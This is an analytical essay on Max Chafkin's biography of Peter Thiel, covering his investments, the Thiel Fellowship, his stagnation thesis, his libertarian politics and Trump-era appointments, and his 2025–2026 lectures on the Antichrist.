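According to the London Review of Books' account of Chafkin's biography, Thiel's doubts about Facebook began well before he told its staff about the moon colonies. In 2006 he tried to persuade Zuckerberg to sell the company to Yahoo for $1 billion, and when Zuckerberg refused, Thiel sold some of his shares. He sold again in August 2012, a few months after the company went public. Primack (2012), in *Where is Peter Thiel?*, put that sale at around 22 million shares and wondered why someone who voiced so many opinions wouldn't explain it. The sale covered most of his stake, according to Reason's *Peter Thiel Sells Majority of His Facebook Stake* (2012), and at about $20 a share it brought in more than $400 million.

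So Thiel seems to have meant it, or at least to have thought the shares were overpriced, which isn't quite the same as thinking the product trivial. That opinion cost him a lot of money, because the share price had risen tenfold by the time of the 2021 review.

One Hacker News commenter on the manifesto pointed out that Thiel had funded the trivia he was complaining about. In Newcomer's *The Contradictarian (w/ Max Chafkin)* (2021), Chafkin and the hosts discuss this inconsistency and wonder whether it might be deliberate.

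Thiel's investments may contradict his stagnation thesis less than they appear to. If regulators have made it nearly impossible to build reactors, an investor who wants a return will buy software companies. Thiel invested where his theory says the growth is, though his investment in Facebook does nothing to end the stagnation he describes.

Thiel started Palantir in 2004, before he had his stagnation theory, because he thought PayPal's methods for catching fraud could also catch terrorists. He told Parloff that better technology could give people more security with less intrusion. In 2008 he was calling for a "New Defense" industry to protect against destructive technologies, so he probably does think Palantir is working on a hard and important problem, although its product is still software.

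He has also invested in physical technology. By 2014 he had a $120 million stake in SpaceX, and a programme called Breakout Labs had given grants to 19 start-ups outside computing, including $350,000 to one that grows leather from animal cells. These grants were tiny compared with the billion dollars or more that he had taken out of Facebook. SpaceX is the most interesting of his investments for the stagnation theory. Gibney's manifesto put the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit at about $19,000, hardly changed since the 1960s, and SpaceX has since cut it dramatically. That supports Thiel's view that people had stopped trying, but it also makes one of his favourite examples of stagnation out of date.

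### The fellowship

Chafkin is scathing about the Thiel Fellowship. He writes that the fellows got "college without the classes", and says of Thiel's attack on universities, "It wasn't an attack on the credentialing system; it was another credential." A former fellow called the events at Thiel's house "the most depressing parties you've ever been to", and fellows ended up competing for a few minutes of Thiel's time. One company Thiel backed, which made a $149 sleep tracker, soon failed. The London Review of Books goes further than Chafkin's quoted words, saying that the first fellows' dreams "came to nothing".

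That was too harsh. By October 2023, 11 of the 271 fellows had founded companies worth at least a billion dollars, and Fortune (2025) credits the programme with more than $100 billion in business value. Its alumni include Dylan Field of Figma, which makes design software, and Lucy Guo of Scale AI. Valuations like these can fall quickly (Forbes's estimate of Field's fortune fell from $6.6 billion to $1.1 billion in under a year), but they are still substantial.

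Chafkin's own verdict is more convincing. The fellowship can be very valuable and still be a credential, as a Stanford degree is. It picks a few exceptionally driven young people, and nobody knows how they would have done without it. It has also done little about stagnation, since its most famous successes are in software and cryptocurrency.

One of the dreams that supposedly came to nothing was a 17-year-old's wish to add 300 years to human life. The review doesn't name this fellow, but it was very probably Laura Deming. Fight Aging!'s *A Profile of Laura Deming, Thiel Foundation Fellowship Recipient* (2011) describes her as a 17-year-old in the first class of fellows who was working on ageing and had joined a research laboratory at 12. Nobody has yet added 300 years to human life, but she went on to found the Longevity Fund, which invests in companies that treat ageing. Longevity Investors'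 *Laura Deming* reports five stock-market flotations across its three funds. She now runs Cradle, which the Milken Institute says is working on medical hibernation for terminally ill patients.

### Artificial intelligence

Thiel has often underrated computing. In 2019 he said that progress in bits was "actually starting to slow down" (reprinted in Mind Matters, 2021). In 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that AI was probably about as important as the internet had been in the late 1990s, and that he wasn't sure it would be enough to end the stagnation. In his 2026 interview he talked of an "AI revolution", mainly to point out how little the universities had contributed to it.

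The advances of 2026 show that Thiel was wrong in 2019, but they don't refute his claim about atoms. Most of them are in work that people do on computers, and since 2009 he has described rapid progress there alongside slow progress elsewhere. He insists that progress has to be measurable. By that standard, AI would have to make energy cheaper, get more good drugs to patients or raise wages.

AI could also settle which of his two explanations is right. If discoveries have simply become harder, plenty of cheap intelligence should help. If regulators are the obstacle, AI will produce many promising drugs and reactor designs that wait years for approval. If new medicines arrive quickly while the FDA works as it does now, Thiel will have been right that progress slowed but wrong about why.

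## How Chafkin connects the ideas to Thiel's politics, 2009 to 2026

Thiel thought governments held technology back, and in April 2009 he wanted to get away from them rather than change them. He explained why in *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), an essay for Cato Unbound, a libertarian think tank's online journal. In the first paragraph he says he stands against "the ideology of the inevitability of the death of every individual". In the second he writes, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible."

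Thiel came to this view gradually. As a student he helped get rid of Stanford's speech codes, but felt he was mostly persuading people who already agreed with him. In Manhattan in the 1990s he found that the smartest believers in free markets were the most pessimistic, because capitalism "simply is not that popular with the crowd". He blamed the later financial crisis on too much debt and on a government that insured people against their own bad bets, and the government responded with more debt and more government. The last American depression without a massive intervention, he says, was in 1920–21, and it was short and led to a boom. Since then the number of people on welfare had grown and women had won the vote, and he calls both groups "notoriously tough for libertarians". He concludes that trying to educate voters is futile.

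The argument works only if freedom mostly means economic freedom, and the history behind it is shaky. In 1947, Swiss men voted by a large majority for a national old-age pension, 24 years before Swiss women could vote in national elections.

The essay does not discuss death after its first paragraph. Thiel refuses to accept either death or majority rule as inevitable, and he looks to technology to escape both. But he never argues that one refusal requires the other, and a person can hope for a much longer life while accepting majority rule.

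After readers objected to the remark about women, Thiel added a note saying that no class of people should lose the vote, though he had "little hope that voting will make things better". Crooked Media, introducing a podcast interview with Chafkin, turned this into the much stronger claim that Thiel believes the country would be better off without voting.

### Three places to go

Thiel suggested escaping to the internet, outer space or the sea. PayPal's founders had wanted to create a currency that no government could control, and he thought Facebook made room for communities that ignored national borders, but he admitted that an escape into a virtual world might be imaginary. Space didn't have that problem, but rockets had improved only modestly since the 1960s, so he didn't expect anyone to live freely there before the second half of this century. In this argument, slow progress is a practical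 problem because it leaves people stuck with their governments. He wrote this six months before he presented the stagnation thesis at the Singularity Summit.

That left seasteading, the building of self-governing settlements at sea, which Thiel considered riskier than the internet but much more realistic than space. He offered its main advocate, Patri Friedman, a programmer and grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, half a million dollars to start a non-profit. Thiel's essay was a reply to Friedman's *Beyond Folk Activism* (Cato Unbound, 2009). Friedman argues there that people try to change politics by persuading one another because that worked in small bands of hunter-gatherers. He says persuasion is useless in a modern state, and that reformers should change the incentives governments face. He reasons that if people could move their homes to another jurisdiction, governments would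 have to compete for them.

Another contributor, Brian Doherty, pointed out that seasteaders would first have to persuade many people that living at sea was a good idea, which is the same folk activism. Governments may also intervene. In 2019 the Thai navy removed a floating cabin off Phuket whose occupants thought they were outside Thai jurisdiction.

Thiel ends the essay with a "deadly race between politics and technology", which he thinks a single person might decide by building "the machinery of freedom". Chafkin told WhoWhatWhy that Thiel's ideology treats technology billionaires as a privileged class. Chafkin has good grounds for this in the essay, where Thiel explains why millions of voters can't be relied on and then puts his hopes in one inventor.

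### Yarvin and Trump

Around this time, Chafkin writes, Thiel began reading Curtis Yarvin, the blogger behind neoreaction, who wrote as Mencius Moldbug. Yarvin disliked democracy as much as Thiel did, but he wanted to reorganise the state rather than leave it. According to Wiener, Chafkin says neoreactionaries also believe that climate science is fraudulent, that inflationary currencies are "diabolical", and that some groups are genetically suited to mastery and others to slavery. Chafkin attributes the first two beliefs to Thiel, but not the third, and Thiel denies them all.

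Chafkin has some support on currencies, since Thiel says PayPal was meant to protect money from "government control and dilution". But Thiel wanted that in the late 1990s, years before Yarvin had a blog. Even if Thiel holds both beliefs, they don't make him a neoreactionary, because plenty of ordinary conservatives also distrust central banks and climate scientists without wanting a chief executive to replace Congress.

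In Chafkin's account, Thiel then looked beyond the usual conservative and libertarian causes for a base closer to the neoreactionaries, and found Trump. Thiel's donations complicate this account, because he kept funding candidates while recommending escape from politics. He gave to the libertarian Ron Paul's presidential campaign in 2007, before he declared politics futile, and later spent nearly $2 million supporting Paul's 2012 run and about as much on Ted Cruz.

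Chafkin calls Trump "a perfect avatar for the political project Thiel had been pursuing". In an excerpt from his book, published by Bloomberg Businessweek in September 2021, he describes that project as an effort to move power from elected legislatures and the mainstream media to "startups and the billionaires who control them". Trump was willing to attack the press and the civil service, but he was a less obvious choice for handing power to startups, since he had spent the campaign attacking Silicon Valley.

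Thiel stuck with Trump when others wavered. In October 2016 the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which Trump boasted about assaulting women, became public, and within days Thiel gave $1.25 million to support him. On election night Thiel sounded more like an investor assessing a founder than a devotee, telling his guests that Trump "was silly enough to get all this attention" and "just serious enough to actually do it".

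### The transition list

A week later Thiel went to Trump Tower with half a dozen aides. Blake Masters, who had co-written *Zero to One* with him, led the group. They were supposed to find officials who would shrink "the administrative state", and they produced a list of 150 names for senior jobs.

Thiel suggested William Happer, a Princeton physicist, and David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist, for Trump's science adviser. Chafkin calls both men climate change deniers. Gelernter had lost part of his right hand to a bomb sent by the Unabomber, who killed people in a campaign against technology. According to the London Review of Books, Thiel presented Gelernter as a martyr for technology, but Trump, who is squeamish about injuries, asked him about the hand and then told him he hadn't got the job. Happer joined the National Security Council in 2018 and left the next year, complaining of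 "brainwashed" colleagues who believed in the dangers of climate change. Happer praised Thiel's refusal to bow to political correctness, but told Chafkin, "I never thought of Peter as very strong in technology."

One of Thiel's candidates to run the Food and Drug Administration was Balaji Srinivasan, an entrepreneur who seemed to doubt that the agency should exist. "For every thalidomide," he had tweeted, "many dead from slowed approvals." This is the clearest case of Thiel trying to turn the stagnation thesis into policy, because he blames regulators for slow progress in medicine and Srinivasan would have removed them. But thalidomide was a bad example for Srinivasan to choose. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, and most of them were born outside the United States because the FDA had refused to approve the drug.

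Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist, took the candidates to meet Trump but didn't endorse them. "Balaji is a genius," Bannon told Chafkin. "But it was too much." By Chafkin's count, Thiel ended up with about a dozen allies in the White House, including his former chief of staff Michael Kratsios, who became the government's chief technology officer.

The London Review of Books calls Thiel a flop as a political disrupter, but in Vanity Fair (2017) Bannon said, "I cannot overstate his impact on the transition," and predicted that Thiel would soon take on responsibilities in intelligence. Thiel never got such a post. A dozen allies is a respectable number for a private investor, but he failed to fill the two jobs most relevant to his ideas about science and medicine.

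### Money and the security state

Chafkin writes that Thiel "wasn't playing for influence. He was playing for money," a judgement he attributes to many people who had worked closely with Thiel. The best evidence is the meeting of technology executives that Thiel organised for Trump in December 2016. Invitations went to the most valuable companies, and exceptions were made to include Elon Musk and Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir. Thiel invited none of Palantir's rivals in defence. Karp got to pitch to the president-elect, and in 2019 Palantir won an Army contract worth at least $800 million.

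But that contract began with a lawsuit, in which a judge ordered the Army, just before the election, to reopen the bidding and consider Palantir. A panel of soldiers later compared Palantir's prototype with one from Raytheon. Karp called the idea of special treatment "completely and utterly ludicrous". Chafkin reports all this but leaves open whether merit or pressure decided the contract.

Chafkin is less careful about the National Institutes of Health. Thiel urged Trump to replace its director, Francis Collins, and Chafkin connects this to Palantir's interest in selling software to the agency. Collins had lunch with Thiel, wrote afterwards that he was eager to learn more about Palantir, and kept his job. The agency gave Palantir a $7 million contract the following year. But that was a small sum for Thiel, who had billions, and he already had another reason to want Collins out, because he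 was unhappy with how the agency treated research on ageing.

Chafkin's evidence about tax is stronger. Since 1999 Thiel had kept shares in his own companies in a Roth IRA, a tax-free retirement account meant for people on ordinary incomes. He paid as little as a thousandth of a penny per share, and by the end of 2019 the account held $5 billion, according to ProPublica. If the tax authorities had decided that he controlled those companies, he could have owed billions. An audit found nothing illegal, but several longtime employees told Chafkin that fear of a crackdown was part of why Thiel took New Zealand citizenship in 2011 and backed Trump in 2016. They are probably right, though the same fear would have been a reason to back almost any Republican.

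Thiel's behaviour in 2020 is hard to explain by money alone. Published estimates put his fortune at about $5 billion, roughly double its size before Trump's election, yet he was calling the Trump White House "the S.S. Minnow", after the boat that runs aground in *Gilligan's Island*. Chafkin thinks Thiel was keeping his distance in case Trump lost, which would explain his public silence but not what he told friends in private.

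Runciman, in the London Review of Books, tries to reconcile Thiel's libertarianism with the money he makes from government. He uses the philosopher Robert Nozick, whom he says Chafkin doesn't discuss. Nozick argued in 1974 that a state may tax people only to protect them and their property. He also argued that without a state, people would pay private firms for protection, and one firm would come to dominate and turn into a minimal state. Runciman argues that such a state still collects a great deal of money for security, and somebody has to receive it. On this view, Thiel can denounce welfare and sell software to the Army without contradicting himself.

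This explains Palantir very well, along with Thiel's investment in Anduril, which sells surveillance technology for the border. It fits the rest of his politics less well. Thiel admires the early DARPA, which spent public money on speculative research, but a minimal state would have no such agency. J.D. Vance proposed breaking up technology companies in his 2021 Senate campaign, which Thiel backed with $10 million, and a minimal state wouldn't do that either. Chafkin says Thiel isn't a libertarian in the conventional sense, and that some libertarians have written to thank him for saying so.

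### The network and Jim O'Neill

The New Republic's reviewer wrote in 2021 that "what matters about Peter Thiel is whom he connects," and dismissed his interest in philosophers as mainly helping his reputation. Later events have tended to support this view. Vance had worked for one of Thiel's investment firms and was once a fierce critic of Trump. Thiel introduced him to Trump at Mar-a-Lago in 2021, according to Fortune (2024). Vance won his Senate seat in 2022 and became vice-president in 2025. Masters had the same backing from Thiel but lost in Arizona.

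David Sacks, Thiel's co-author from their Stanford days, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Mathews (2025), in *Peter Thiel's protégés*, also counted the nominees for ambassador to Denmark and deputy health secretary among the people who have a history with Thiel.

The deputy health secretary was Jim O'Neill, a former managing director of Thiel's hedge fund. He had also run the Thiel Foundation, where he helped start the fellowship, and later led the SENS Research Foundation, the ageing-research charity. Some of Silicon Valley's elite had pushed for him to run the department, according to Axios' *Trump's latest appointments hand Silicon Valley a win* (2024), but Trump chose Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and made O'Neill his deputy. O'Neill took office in June 2025 and later that summer became interim head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as well, The Daily Beast reported.

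The health department includes the FDA and the National Institutes of Health, the two agencies Thiel had tried to shake up in 2016. O'Neill, an old colleague of his from the longevity movement, was now the department's second in command. This was a much better result for Thiel than the 150 names had produced, but it doesn't prove that he arranged it. O'Neill had other powerful supporters, and Sacks and Musk had their own money and connections.

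The New Republic separates Thiel's network from his ideas too sharply, since he found many of the people in it through those ideas. He met Sacks through a student paper he had founded to fight campus liberalism, and he hired O'Neill to run a foundation that paid for research on ageing and for teenagers to skip college.

### Stagnation and faith

In his 2025 interview with Ross Douthat, Thiel said he had seen Trump as a way to disrupt stagnation. He had hoped that Trump would at least get people to talk honestly about decline, and he admitted that this now looked like a fantasy. He had described Trump similarly in 2016, which makes it less likely that he was improving his motives in hindsight. In his convention speech that year, quoted by BuzzFeed News, he said Trump meant a return to "that bright future" and not to the past.

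The explanation accounts for Thiel's attempt to put Srinivasan in charge of the FDA. It explains much less of his support for mass deportations, which wouldn't help build nuclear reactors faster. Chafkin's point about political correctness explains more of that support, and Thiel could easily have both motives.

Wiener also calls Thiel's faith "under-examined" in Chafkin's book, and quotes him telling an audience in 2015 that Christianity was "the prism with which I look at the whole world". In 2004 Thiel gave a paper at a Stanford symposium on politics and the apocalypse, later published as "The Straussian Moment". He drew on René Girard, his mentor at Stanford, who taught that people copy one another's desires and so become rivals. Thiel argued that countries were copying one another's nuclear weapons, and that the world would end up with either "limitless violence" or "the peace of the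 kingdom of God". In 2015 he wrote in the religious magazine First Things that technology could help build part of that kingdom on earth.

In Newcomer's *Silicon Valley's Neighborhood Sauron*, Chafkin says that when people look into Thiel's religious and philosophical interests, "there isn't always as much of a there there" as his fans would like. His example is a passage, supposedly from *The Lord of the Rings*, that Thiel put in his school yearbook and later quoted in an interview. Chafkin found that it came from a cartoon film of *The Hobbit*. It's a good catch, but a mistake Thiel made about Tolkien as a teenager is very weak evidence about whether he believes in God as an adult.

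### The Antichrist

In September 2025 Thiel began four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the false messiah who in Christian tradition deceives the world before Christ returns. The Washington Post obtained recordings of the lectures, which lasted about eight hours in all. Thiel said the Antichrist would have been a mad scientist in the seventeenth or eighteenth century, but would now be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Gizmodo noted that Thiel used to fund Yudkowsky's work. In the second lecture, according to Reason (2025), Thiel called them and the philosopher Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science".

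*Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Thiel developed the idea in two essays for First Things and another set of lectures in Rome in March 2026. In Thiel's account, the Antichrist comes to power by offering "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul. People fear nuclear war, climate change and AI, so they accept global treaties and regulators, which give a single ruler the means to control the world. The legionnaires don't know they are helping him. Thiel takes much of this from a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, whose Antichrist is a popular humanitarian. More recently, he has reportedly extended the argument to Pope Leo XIV, who is open to regulating AI.

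The lectures recast the Cato essay's race between politics and technology in biblical terms. In 2009 Thiel complained that there were no truly free places left, and a world government would ensure that none existed. Reason calls the lectures' hostility to a single world state "unmistakably libertarian".

Thiel describes his opponents unfairly. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, not all science. People also can't use Thiel's argument to tell a dangerous treaty from a useful one, because a treaty that did prevent a nuclear war would promise peace and safety too. Thiel himself took the danger of nuclear war seriously in 2004.

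Lichtenberg objects that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Palantir benefits when governments don't regulate surveillance technology, and Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might find Palantir's software useful. Lichtenberg's suspicion is reasonable, but Thiel was lecturing on the apocalypse in 2004, long before anyone proposed serious rules for AI, so his interest in the subject is probably sincere. He chose his villains more recently, though, and the choice suits his investments.

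Chafkin wrote about the lectures six days before they started, in Bloomberg Businessweek's *Peter Thiel Tries On the Antichrist for Size* (2025). The headline makes the subject sound like a costume, which is close to what Chafkin told Newcomer, though an editor may have written it. He doesn't seem to have said publicly whether the lectures changed his mind. Wiener's objection has grown stronger since 2021, because Thiel has put a lot of work into a subject that won't help Palantir win contracts. He spent eight hours lecturing on the Antichrist, repeated the lectures near the Vatican and published two essays on the subject.
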